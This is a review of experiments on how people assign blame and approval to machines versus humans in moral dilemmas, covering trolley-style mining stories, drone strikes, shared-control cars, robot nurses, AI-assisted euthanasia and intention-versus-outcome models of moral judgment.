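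*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* attributes the conflict with the mining studies mainly to the type of dilemma. Its stories, which include the footbridge dilemma, require the agent to kill someone personally, whereas the agent in the mine operates a switch. The paper treats the wording of the question as a less likely cause, because ratings of blame and of morality often agree. But they do not always agree. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students judged the AI more harshly on two of the four questions and no differently on the other two.

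### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a story about pollution instead of a sacrificial dilemma. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and he either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season made many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and no one suffered.

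Participants thought the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot or a human employee. But they blamed the robot somewhat less in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome, and were especially lenient toward it when people fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people were harmed than if the rain prevented any harm. People usually do the opposite with humans, blaming them more when things turn out badly.

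Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, which in this story could be someone at the farming company that runs the fields. The evidence for this odd effect is weak, since the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078).

Jarvis always acts, so the experiment does not show how people judge passive machines. Its results are consistent with the 2016 mining study, in which people were lenient toward robots that acted. People are not lenient toward every machine, however. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias toward blaming driverless cars.

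### What could explain the conflict?

The table compares the main experiments. Only some of them asked people to judge an agent that did nothing.

| Study | Participants | Machine | Inaction included? | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, trolley | 195 students, China | AI program | Yes | More blame for either choice |
| Zhang and colleagues, footbridge | 194 students, China | AI program | Yes | Same blame |
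| Zhang and colleagues, both stories | 236 students, China | AI program | Yes | Same blame overall |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 159 people, Bulgaria | Humanoid robot | No | Less blame |
| Sundvall and colleagues | 3,752 people, Finland, Czech Republic and English-speaking countries | Robot, drone or android | No | Lower approval, mainly for the worse choice |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | 150 in Finland, 398 online | Pictures of robot faces | Yes | Less moral if the robot looked eerie |
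| *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, photographs | 624 online | Photographs of whole robots | Yes | Creepy robots less moral for acting, more moral for refusing |
| Stuart and Kneer | 513 people, United States | Robot that makes its own decisions | No | Somewhat less blame |

Nationality is unlikely to be the main cause. Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that the asymmetry differed between Japan and the United States, and the rescue experiments gave broadly similar results in Czech and English. Zhang and colleagues got different results across experiments with the same kind of students.

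The way the agent has to kill is a better candidate explanation. In the two footbridge tests by Zhang and colleagues, students gave the AI about two points less blame than the human for standing by, a negligible difference. Scheutz and Malle also found no difference between robot and human when they rewrote the mining story so that the miner's body slowed the train. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people even preferred that creepy robots refuse. None of these experiments found that people blamed a machine more than a human for declining to kill someone with its own hands or to use a person's body as a brake. Perhaps standing by no longer looks like a failure when the alternative is so repellent. But Chu and Liu's participants were more willing to require the push from a robot than from a human, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

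The difference can also depend on whether people are asked about blame or wrongness. In both the pollution story and the first trolley experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people blamed the human and the machine differently but thought their actions about equally wrong. But people blamed the machine more in one experiment and less in the other, so the choice of question cannot fully explain why the findings conflict.

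Some of the leniency toward the robot in the pollution story may come from participants who reject the idea of blaming a robot. Komatsu and colleagues set such participants aside, but Stuart and Kneer do not report doing so. These participants cannot explain the extra blame that Zhang and colleagues found for the AI, because they would have lowered its blame scores.

The effect of the machine's appearance remains unclear, and the studies presented humanoid robots in different ways. Malle and Scheutz used drawings in their mining studies, and people treated a humanoid robot much like a human. Hristova and Grinberg, in Bulgaria, used a written description, and people blamed the humanoid robot less than a human. Laakasuo and colleagues, in Helsinki, used robot faces chosen because they made people uneasy, and people thought less of those robots' decisions.

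### When do people blame a passive machine more?

Zhang and colleagues' figures provide some independent support for the finding that an AI gets more blame than a human for leaving the trolley alone. Students in the first experiment gave the AI 9.8 points more blame for this, and the difference was 10.4 points in the third experiment's trolley story. The difference for redirecting the trolley was much less stable, with the AI getting 14.9 points more blame than the human in the first experiment and 3.3 points less in the third. Combining the two differences for inaction, weighted by their standard errors, gives about 10 points with a margin of error of about 7. Zhang and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it is weaker evidence than a planned test because it was chosen after seeing the results. Still, the combined difference is close to the 8 and 9 points that Komatsu and colleagues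 found.

The evidence that people blame a passive machine more than a passive human is therefore strongest under fairly narrow conditions. The machine can save several people by operating a switch or a similar device, but one person will die as a side effect. Participants accept that a machine can deserve blame, and researchers ask them how much the agent deserves. Here, people in the United States, Japan and China have typically given a passive machine up to about 10 more points of blame out of 100 than a passive human. In the study by Komatsu and colleagues, the difference was larger among people who had already called the sacrifice permissible. Even in these cases, most experiments found that people blamed the machine at least as much for making the sacrifice as for standing by.

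## How are machines judged when acting means overriding an order or a person?

In the mining story, nobody has told the robot what to do and nobody else is at the controls, but machines usually work under someone's authority. A military drone has commanders, a nursing robot has a supervising doctor and a patient, and a driver-assistance system has a driver. Such a machine may have to disobey an order, take control from a person, or do something to a person who objects. Researchers have studied all three situations but have rarely separated them.

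### A drone strike that endangers a child

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, adapted a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the missile may also kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Cancelling goes against a decision that the agent's superiors have approved, so it isn't quite the same as standing by.

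In the first of three studies, 720 Americans recruited online each read one version. The researchers left out anyone whose written explanation denied that a machine could be a moral agent. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, which weakens the comparison with the pilot.

Among the remaining participants, more called cancelling wrong (26%) than launching (15%) when the pilot was human. For the two machines combined, more called launching wrong (28%) than cancelling (20%). The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p = .02).

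Blame followed a similar pattern. Malle and colleagues found that participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision. The gap in blame between cancelling and launching was 14.4 points larger for the pilot than for the machines (p = .017). The pilot got more blame than the machines for cancelling (by 0.28 standard deviations) and somewhat less for launching (by 0.16).

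In the mining experiments, people tended to blame a robot more than a human for failing to act, but here they blamed the human more for calling off the action. The idea that people generally demand that machines intervene cannot explain both results.

The next two studies tested whether people wanted different things from the pilot and the machines. Participants said what the agent should do before they learned its decision, whereas the mining studies had asked only about permission. The answers hardly differed, with about 83% wanting the pilot to launch, 83% the AI, and 80% the drone (p = .23). Yet the second of these studies, with 549 participants, again found the difference in blame between the pilot and the AI (p = .003).

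### How an order can excuse a human

If people want the same decision from a pilot and a machine but blame them differently for it, a difference in norms can't explain the difference in blame. Malle and colleagues suggest that people accept different justifications from each. A pilot belongs to a chain of command and owes his superiors obedience. Their approval partly excuses him for endangering the child if he launches, but if he cancels, he has gone against them and needs a better reason. People may see a machine as more independent, so that the commanders' approval neither excuses it for launching nor counts against it for cancelling.

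If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink when the machine seems less independent or the human seems more independent. The third study, with 556 participants, tested both predictions. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only at first mention, the difference between the drone and the pilot was no longer significant (p = .24). In another version, the pilot checked with his commanders and was given full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the authorized pilot got only 8.5 points more.

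Both results fit the explanation, but neither is strong. The change in the pilot's gap narrowly missed significance (p = .07). The effect for the less autonomous drone was about half the size of the earlier effects, but Malle and colleagues did not report a test of whether it was reliably smaller. Besides changing the pilot's place in the hierarchy, giving him full authority may have led readers to think the strike was less urgent, which would make cancelling look more reasonable for any agent. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test a drone with the same authority.

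There is also some evidence that people respond to a machine's rank. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simple air-traffic control game with AI teammates that wore one, two or three stars. Players accepted more of the blame for failures when their teammate looked human and had a low rank. The study was very small, and players were dividing blame between themselves and a teammate rather than judging a stranger. Still, it suggests that people can treat a machine as a subordinate if its rank is obvious, which is consistent with the idea that they don't do so by default.

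### When a person and a machine share the driving

Shared-control cars raise a different problem, because the machine's partner is a person who may be making a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who monitors the primary driver and can take over. The machine is the secondary driver in Toyota's Guardian system and the primary driver in Tesla's Autopilot, which the human is supposed to monitor.

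The researchers compared two kinds of fatal error:

- In a missed intervention, the primary driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve.
- In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course, and the secondary driver takes over and swerves into a pedestrian.

In the first study, 786 Americans read one story of each kind about the same car. They rated how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death. Answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues averaged them. The table gives these averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

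| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Missed intervention: primary | Missed intervention: secondary | Bad intervention: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 84.2 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 83.9 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 | 86.9 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 | 81.1 |

After a bad intervention, it made almost no difference whether the secondary driver was a human or a machine. A machine that wrongly took control from a person got 83.9 points, about the same as a person who did the same. People therefore did not penalize the machine more for overriding a human. But the override had needlessly killed a pedestrian, and the scores were already high, which left little room for an added penalty.

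Participants were much more lenient toward a machine than toward a human who failed to intervene, but only if the machine shared the car with a human. A machine that failed to correct a human driver's error received 20 points less blame than a human who failed to correct the same error. In the mining studies, by contrast, people tended to blame a robot more for standing by.

The machine seems to score lower only when there is also a human to blame. The second study, with 779 participants, added cars with only one driver. A human driving alone who failed to swerve got 75.7 points, and a machine in the same position got 75.6. When the machine shared control, its score fell to 59.5 as the primary driver and 48.5 as the secondary driver. The human's score did not drop in this way when control was shared. The first study shows the same imbalance, because a human secondary driver scored about the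 same whether the primary driver was a human or a machine.

Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, both before and after reading about the accident, so the leniency did not come from a belief that machines were less capable. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine. If so, they might prefer to blame a human when one is available.

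*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020), is the published version of the research and extended it to five studies. In all five, participants blamed humans more than machines for missed interventions. The direction of this effect is better established than its size, which was about 17 points in the first two studies, 3.6 in the third, 10.7 in the fourth and 2.6 in the fifth, which had by far the most participants (2,000).

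In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck. Press reports focused on the driver and spread a rumor, for which investigators found no evidence, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and Levine argue that if juries also tend to blame the human when driver and car both fail, manufacturers will face too little pressure to improve their cars, and the government may have to set safety rules instead.

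### A closer comparison with the mining story

Failing to correct an error differs from refusing to sacrifice someone. In the first two car studies, swerving would have saved the pedestrian without harming anyone else, so the agent had no reason to stand by. The third study used a dilemma in which the car would kill five pedestrians if it stayed on course and one if it swerved.

This study also included cars with a single driver, which can be compared directly with the mine. In the preprint's figures, a human who stayed on course and let the five die scored 38.1, and a machine that did the same scored 35.5. People therefore did not judge the passive machine more harshly than the passive human, even though the choice was close to the trolley problem.

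The comparison is inexact because the scores again combine blame with causal responsibility, and the "machine" was the car for some participants and the manufacturer or programmer for others. Participants also rated the person sitting in the self-driving car, and some may have moved blame from the machine to this passenger, who got 19.1 points for doing nothing. Still, the result is further evidence that people do not always blame passive machines more in dilemmas of this type.

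### When neither agent supervises the other

In the shared-control cars, one driver is responsible for correcting the other. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) instead examines cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harmful outcome. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which an agent either broke or followed a norm.

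People blamed agents more when they broke a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same standards as humans if they see the machines as autonomous.

This agrees with the car studies' results for bad interventions, in which people blamed the driver who made the error, whether human or machine. It conflicts with the results for missed interventions, in which having a human partner reduced the machine's blame but having a machine partner did not reduce the human's. The supervisory relationship might explain the conflict. People may think that a human who shares a car with a machine keeps the final responsibility, even when the machine is supposed to be monitoring, but not think that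 one independent agent is responsible for another. No study has tested this by changing only the relationship between the two agents.

The drone studies are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that only norm violations matter. Most participants thought that both the pilot and the machines should launch, so cancelling violated the same norm for all of them, but participants still blamed the pilot more for cancelling. Malle and colleagues suggest that people thought only the pilot was bound by the commanders, even though the machines had the same ones.

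### A nursing robot and an unwilling patient

The child who may be harmed in the drone story knows nothing about the decision, but a medical patient can object. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues wrote a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses medication. The supervising doctor has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information suggesting that the medication isn't strictly necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

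The researchers first read the version with a forceful robot to 30 Finnish care home residents with an average age of 80. The most common reactions were fear and aversion. Many residents focused so much on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a human would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Others pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient, whereas nobody could negotiate with the robot.

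Four experiments then compared human and robot nurses. Participants rated the decision on ten items, such as whether it was "morally right" or "inhumane". Laakasuo and colleagues combined these ratings into one seven-point scale of approval, which is a broader measure than blame.

In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, people approved of the robot almost a full point less than the human when it forced the medication. When the nurse disobeyed and left the patient alone, they approved of the robot and the human about equally. The other three experiments all found lower approval for the robot that used force, and each one tested a possible explanation:

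- **Competence.** Laakasuo and colleagues told 981 online participants that the nurse was either very good at the job or constantly made mistakes. Approval of the robot that used force was lower than approval of the human by 0.58 points when both were competent and by 0.68 when both were incompetent.
- **Outcome.** For 267 people, the story ended with the patient either unchanged or dead from a sudden illness the next day. People approved less of every decision if the patient died, but they still approved less of force by the robot in both cases.
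- **Source of the order.** For 500 people, the doctor was either a human or an AI called Walter. The difference between the robot and the human was about the same whichever doctor had given the order.

In the competence experiment, when the human nurse was incompetent, participants approved of obeying the doctor 0.35 points more than disobeying. They did not make this distinction for an incompetent robot, and they judged its disobedience more leniently than an incompetent human's. The chain-of-command explanation predicts this pattern if people think an incompetent human nurse has a special duty to defer to a doctor but do not think a robot has one. The researchers had no ready explanation for the difference.

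Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of a moral principle, such as respect for a patient's wishes. They describe their results as agreeing with the drone studies in one place and as the opposite in another, and both descriptions are partly right. In both cases, people judged the machine more harshly than the human for carrying out the order. But participants in the drone studies mostly wanted the agent to follow the order, while people reading about the nurse generally preferred that the nurse ignore it.

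### Turning off life support

The same research group later studied euthanasia, a more serious decision. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most of the experiments deal with passive euthanasia, which means letting a patient die by withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. In the main story, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor decides whether to turn off the ventilator that keeps him alive.

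In the first experiment, 628 English speakers approved of turning it off more than of keeping it on. They approved of a human's decision to turn it off 0.76 points more than a robot's, on a seven-point scale, but rated the two alike when the doctor kept it on. A sample of 301 Czech speakers showed the same pattern, with a 0.52-point difference for turning it off. The robot therefore lost approval for the decision people generally preferred, unlike the nursing robot, which had lost approval for the one they generally disliked.

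The next three experiments varied how much of the process was automated. One agent reviewed the case and recommended turning off the ventilator, and another made the decision. Participants in Finland and online approved most when both agents were human. Approval was lower when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human made the decision. A larger experiment, with 1,154 people, tested all four combinations and found that approval of turning off the ventilator fell steadily from an all-human team to an all-machine team. Approval of keeping Andy alive did not depend on the make-up of the team.

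In the nursing experiments, by contrast, replacing the human doctor with an AI did not make people disapprove more of a robot that used force. People therefore do not always object to adding a machine to a chain of decisions. They objected when the decision was about ending a life, but apparently not when it was about forced medication.

Laakasuo and colleagues also tested whether the patient's own wishes mattered. They had 830 people read about a conscious, terminally ill man who felt he was suffocating and repeatedly asked the doctor to end his suffering. The doctor withheld a respirator, withdrew it, gave him pain relief that also killed him, or deliberately gave him a fatal dose of sedatives. People approved of the human doctor more than the robot doctor by an average of 0.43 points. The difference was statistically significant for every method except withdrawing the respirator, which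 most resembled Andy's case.

The researchers infer, on thin evidence, that the difference may disappear if the patient is conscious and asks to die. For withdrawal, approval was still 0.29 points higher for the human, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 points in the robot's favor to 0.70 in the human's, wide enough to include the difference found in the Czech sample. The experiment also found no significant overall interaction between the agent and the method. Its abstract reports that the difference disappeared for active euthanasia, including a lethal injection, but in the results people still approved less of a robot that gave the fatal dose. A patient's consent may reduce the objection to a robot, but the objection remained in most versions of the story.

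Doubts about the robot's ability explain part of the objection. When the story described both doctors as highly competent, participants approved about equally of the human and the robot for turning off Andy's ventilator. But they now approved more of the human for keeping it on, by 0.47 points, so the difference moved to the other decision. In another experiment, 1,097 people judged AI doctors, and approved slightly more of an AI that could explain how it had reached its decision. An AI that couldn't would have needed to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to earn the same approval. The experiment had no human doctor, so it cannot show how much of the difference between humans and machines comes from a lack of explanation.

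Laakasuo and colleagues registered their plans in advance but call all the studies exploratory, because none of their hypotheses held up consistently. They acknowledge that no existing theory predicts which decisions people will judge differently when a machine makes them.

### Disobeying an order and overriding a person

People do not seem to mind disobedience more in a machine than in a human. They blamed a drone or an AI less than a pilot for cancelling an approved strike, and they approved of a disobedient nursing robot about as much as of a disobedient human nurse. They approved equally of human and robot doctors who rejected a recommendation to turn off Andy's ventilator, although a recommendation is weaker than an order. *Innocence over utilitarianism* cites the drone and nursing studies as evidence that people hold machines to different standards, rather than simply thinking worse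 of every decision a machine makes.

Orders seem to matter more as an excuse. In both the drone strike and the forced medication, people judged a human who carried out a harmful order more favorably than a machine that did the same. This fits the chain-of-command explanation and may also help explain why the mining results were different. The repairman had no order to excuse him for switching the train and killing the miner, and people blamed him more than the robot. This explanation of the mining results is speculative because nobody has repeated the experiment with a supervisor who gives an order.

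The nursing experiments suggest that people object when a machine overrides the person it affects, but the experiments cannot isolate that objection. The nurse who leaves the patient alone disobeys the doctor, respects the patient's wishes and refrains from using force, so people might approve for any of these reasons. They might also think that the nurse was right about the medication, since the story suggests that the patient could do without it.

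The euthanasia results also count against the idea that overriding someone's wishes is the whole explanation. Andy was unconscious and had expressed no wish, yet people approved less of the robot that turned off his ventilator. The man with the terminal illness asked to die, and people still approved less of the robot in three of the four versions. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that ending an unconscious patient's life also violates his autonomy. But if a decision can violate the autonomy of someone who has expressed no wish, it is hard to say which medical decisions would not, and the explanation predicts much less.

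Changing the doctor's order could separate the two possible objections, that the nurse disobeyed the doctor and that the nurse overrode the patient. If the doctor said to respect the patient's refusal, a nurse who forced the medication anyway would be doing both, and a nurse who followed the order would be doing neither. None of these studies included such an order. The machines in them disobeyed only by holding back from harming someone, so the approval they received is weak evidence of how people would judge a machine that disobeyed in order to impose something on a person.

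## Why would people expect a machine to act?

People seem more willing to excuse a pilot or a nurse for following an order than to excuse a machine for doing so. They may also be more forgiving of humans when nobody has given an order. For example, they may see a reason to forgive a repairman who let four miners die, but no such reason to forgive a robot that did the same. Other researchers think people judge machines mainly by results, or that judgments depend on how much of a mind the machine seems to have.

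Studies of Americans have mostly found the same norms for humans and robots, so the word "expect" is slightly misleading here. The main thing to explain is a modest difference in blame, which can appear even when people want the same thing from both agents.

### An excuse that only humans get

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easy to simulate and justify a human's decision, but hard to do the same for a robot's. In the mine, readers would imagine themselves as the repairman, feel how hard it is to throw a switch that kills a man, and forgive him for failing to do it. They couldn't easily imagine how the robot would experience that choice, so they wouldn't make the same allowance for its failure.

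This explanation fits a theory in which people first decide whether an agent has violated a norm and then consider its reasons. Excuses matter only in the second step, so people could hold a human and a robot to the same norm and still blame the robot more, as Komatsu and colleagues found in the United States. The theory would also explain why the extra blame for a passive robot was larger among participants who had already called the sacrifice permissible, since excuses matter most to people who think the agent has done wrong.

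The explanation also gave Komatsu and colleagues reason to expect the same difference in blame in Japan as in the United States, because imagining another person's choice is a general human ability. Their results broadly matched this expectation.

The footbridge dilemma is harder to explain. The Chinese students in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* blamed the AI and the human about equally for not pushing a stranger to his death. Under the theory, they should have blamed the AI much more, because almost anyone can imagine being unable to push and would therefore excuse the human. Perhaps the students saw nothing to excuse because they did not regard the refusal as a failure. That explanation fits the theory, but it means researchers need to know what people consider a failure before they can predict blame.

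There is little direct evidence that people imagine the two choices differently. Komatsu and colleagues inferred it from the blame ratings and reported no measure of how easily participants could put themselves in either agent's place. Participants' written explanations don't obviously support it either. According to Malle and Scheutz, most people in the first studies justified their judgments of humans and robots by the same criteria, such as how many people lived or died, whether the action was permissible, and whether the agent could choose. If many people had excused only the human because killing is hard, their explanations should have differed more, unless they didn't realize they were doing so.

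### Judging humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposes a different explanation based on dozens of experiments with thousands of Americans: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." The experiments used stories that each had a human version and a machine version. In one, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a warning system fails to alert a coastal town to a tsunami. People were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

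The principle comes from a statistical model that predicts how wrong people will think an action is (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) they think it is. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the model to new data from Britain. With every rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, they obtained these equations:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
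- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The last term, harm multiplied by intention, represents people's extra condemnation of harm done on purpose. For a severe accident (H = 1, I = 0), the equations give a wrongness of 0.37 for a human and 0.53 for a machine. For severe, fully intended harm (H = 1, I = 1), they give 0.96 for the human and 0.91 for the machine. A simple bias against machines doesn't explain this pattern, since people judge the machine more harshly for the accident but slightly less harshly for the deliberate harm.

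None of the stories was about a runaway train, but the equations show how the principle might apply to one. Suppose, using invented inputs, that people see standing by as very harmful but not very intentional (H = 0.8, I = 0.2), and switching the train as less harmful but clearly intentional (H = 0.4, I = 0.8). The predicted wrongness is then 0.43 for standing by and 0.61 for acting if the agent is human, and 0.53 and 0.56 if it is a machine. This closely resembles the pattern in the mining studies. The machine is judged more harshly than the human for standing by and more leniently for acting, and its two scores are close together.

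The prediction depends on people seeing inaction as less intentional than action. Jamison and colleagues found that people think an agent intended harm more if it acted, but the repairman and the robot both "decide" not to switch the train. If people think that decision is as intentional as switching (I = 0.8), the equations give 0.77 for the human who stands by and 0.74 for the machine, so the machine is no longer judged more harshly. The model also predicts judgments of wrongness, whereas the mining studies found the difference more consistently in blame.

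Other results count against the principle more directly. In the first mining experiment of 2016, the asymmetry disappeared when the switch was described as directing the train "toward the single miner", even though the outcomes were the same. In the rescue experiments, people approved more of a robot that saved one innocent fisherman than of one that saved two drunk motorboaters, so if they were judging by outcomes, they were considering more than the number of survivors. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a robot less when its pollution made people ill than when it did not.

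In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) varied the outcome of an AI's decision in two of their three studies, which had 1,153 participants altogether. In the scenario, a hospital's AI wrongly classified an emergency patient as non-critical. After a long wait, the patient either received medication or died without proper care. People blamed the AI more if the patient died, but the outcome explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they blamed it in one study and 4% in the other. The outcome explained 7% and 8% of the variation in blame for the hospital, which had chosen to use the AI.

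Hidalgo's principle implies that outcomes should matter more for the machine. The comparison tests this only indirectly, because the hospital and the AI had different roles and no version had a human making the same mistake. But it suggests that bad outcomes don't make people especially likely to blame machines.

### Does it matter whether the machine can think or feel?

Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. People usually credit machines with some agency but almost no experience. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo asked whether either capacity would make people judge a machine more as they judge a human.

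Of the 719 people recruited in Britain, 625 gave valid responses. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, each with high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's actions were in nine stories. Alice plagiarized song lyrics in one, gave women smaller raises in another, and swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian in a third.

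People judged a machine more like a human when it was described as more agentic. They gave less weight to harm alone and more to the combination of harm and intention. The average distance between the human and machine equations, over all levels of harm and intention, was 0.068 for a low-agency machine and 0.030 for a high-agency one. These distances are approximate because the researchers dropped every term that was not statistically reliable in both versions of their analysis. They found no reliable effect of experience.

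The table applies their equations to the two extreme cases and to the invented values for the train.

| Predicted wrongness (0 to 1) | Severe accident | Severe deliberate harm | Standing by | Switching the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| High-agency machine | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With these values, people would judge only the low-agency machine more harshly for standing by than for acting. If people assumed the humanoid robot was better at thinking, this could explain why a mechanical-looking robot seemed to produce the reversal in 2016 and a humanoid one did not. It would not explain why the stationary AI also followed the human pattern.

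The experiment had no story in which Alice could prevent a harm by causing a smaller one. The closest was a tsunami story, in which she could save half a town for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. She took the chance and failed. The drone experiments also raise a difficulty, because when Malle and colleagues put less emphasis on the drone's autonomy, people's judgments of it moved closer to their judgments of the human pilot. Judgments of a machine with less agency should have moved further away. But autonomy, in the sense of not answering to anyone, may differ from the ability to plan.

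### Would people rather the machine did not decide at all?

All three explanations assume that people accept the machine as the decision-maker. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that they often do not. In most of its nine studies, Americans and Canadians read about a human or a computer in charge of a serious decision. They rated whether it was appropriate for that agent to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

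| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, successful and failed versions combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

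People objected to the machine even when the outcome was good. A good outcome raised the scores in the missile story, but Bigman and Gray found no reliable evidence that it raised them more for the machine than for the officer (p = .112). Hidalgo's principle does not predict this result either.

The aversion was hard to remove. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions did not significantly change how permissible people found it. When people chose between a doctor who was right 75% of the time and a computer that was right 95% of the time, 72% chose the computer. But when each person rated only one of them, the computer's higher success rate did not reliably raise its ratings.

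Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to people seeing machines as lacking a mind. Participants who thought the decision-maker had less agency and less capacity to feel also found it less permissible for it to decide. This evidence is mostly correlational, and the one attempt to make the machine seem more able to feel did not make it more acceptable for the machine to decide.

People may object to machines making life-and-death decisions and still blame a robot for leaving a train alone, perhaps because they judge whether a machine should have a decision separately from how well it decides. Someone may think that a hospital should never have left a student in charge of a ward at night, and still blame the student for ignoring an alarm. Bigman and Gray measured only whether the agent should have the decision, and they acknowledge that blame might follow a different pattern. In the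 mine, the robot already has the decision, and the question is whether it chose badly.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reviews other experiments in which people hesitated to let an algorithm make a choice that would affect a third party. None of this research shows that people would prefer a machine to do nothing once the choice is left to it.

People may want a human to decide instead of a machine. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should make the decision about the child's surgery. Only 4 chose the computer, while 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. In the mining story, the robot has nobody to hand the decision to. If it does nothing, it has still made a life-and-death decision, and four miners die because of it, so standing by does not satisfy someone who wanted a human in charge.

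This distinction probably explains most of the contradiction, but the two kinds of judgment are not completely separate. In the first Chinese trolley experiment, students blamed the AI more than the human whichever option it chose, which suggests they objected to it deciding at all. But they did not rate its behavior as less permissible than the human's. To learn how the two judgments are related, researchers would have to ask the same people whether the machine should have been allowed to decide and how much they blame it for the result.

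*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* offers another explanation, that people are averse to certain decisions by machines rather than to machines making decisions at all. A general aversion should affect every decision equally, but people disapproved of a robot nurse more than a human nurse only when the nurse forced medication on a patient, not when the nurse left the patient alone. Bigman and Gray's stories cannot rule this out, because whenever they stated the machine's decision, it was to operate or to fire a missile, never to refrain.

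Still, people also objected strongly to machines making driving and parole decisions when the researchers had not said what the machines would decide. An aversion to particular choices can explain those results only if participants imagined that the machines would choose badly. It seems more likely that people have some general reluctance to put machines in charge, and object to some of the machines' decisions more than others.

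### Is it really blame?

A skeptic might say that these findings matter little because nobody can really blame a machine. People who use the slider to blame a robot might only mean that it caused the deaths, or that its makers did something wrong. Among the participants in the mining studies who rejected the robot as a target of blame, some wrote that it had no moral compass or conscious thought, and others that it was only following a program written by humans.

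Lima and colleagues' participants also disagreed about whether a machine can be blamed. Besides the hospital story, the study included one about an AI that rejected Taylor's job application. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organization using it deserved, and then explained their ratings of the AI. Those who wrote that software cannot be blamed gave the AI almost no blame, while those who pointed to its part in the decision blamed it about as much as the developer and the organization.

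These explanations predicted blame for the AI much better than anything in the stories did. A model that included them explained 44% of the variation in its blame, compared with 3% for a model without them. This is partly to be expected, because people wrote the explanations to justify ratings they had just given. But it shows that an average blame score for a machine can combine two very different groups, and a moderate average may describe few people in either.

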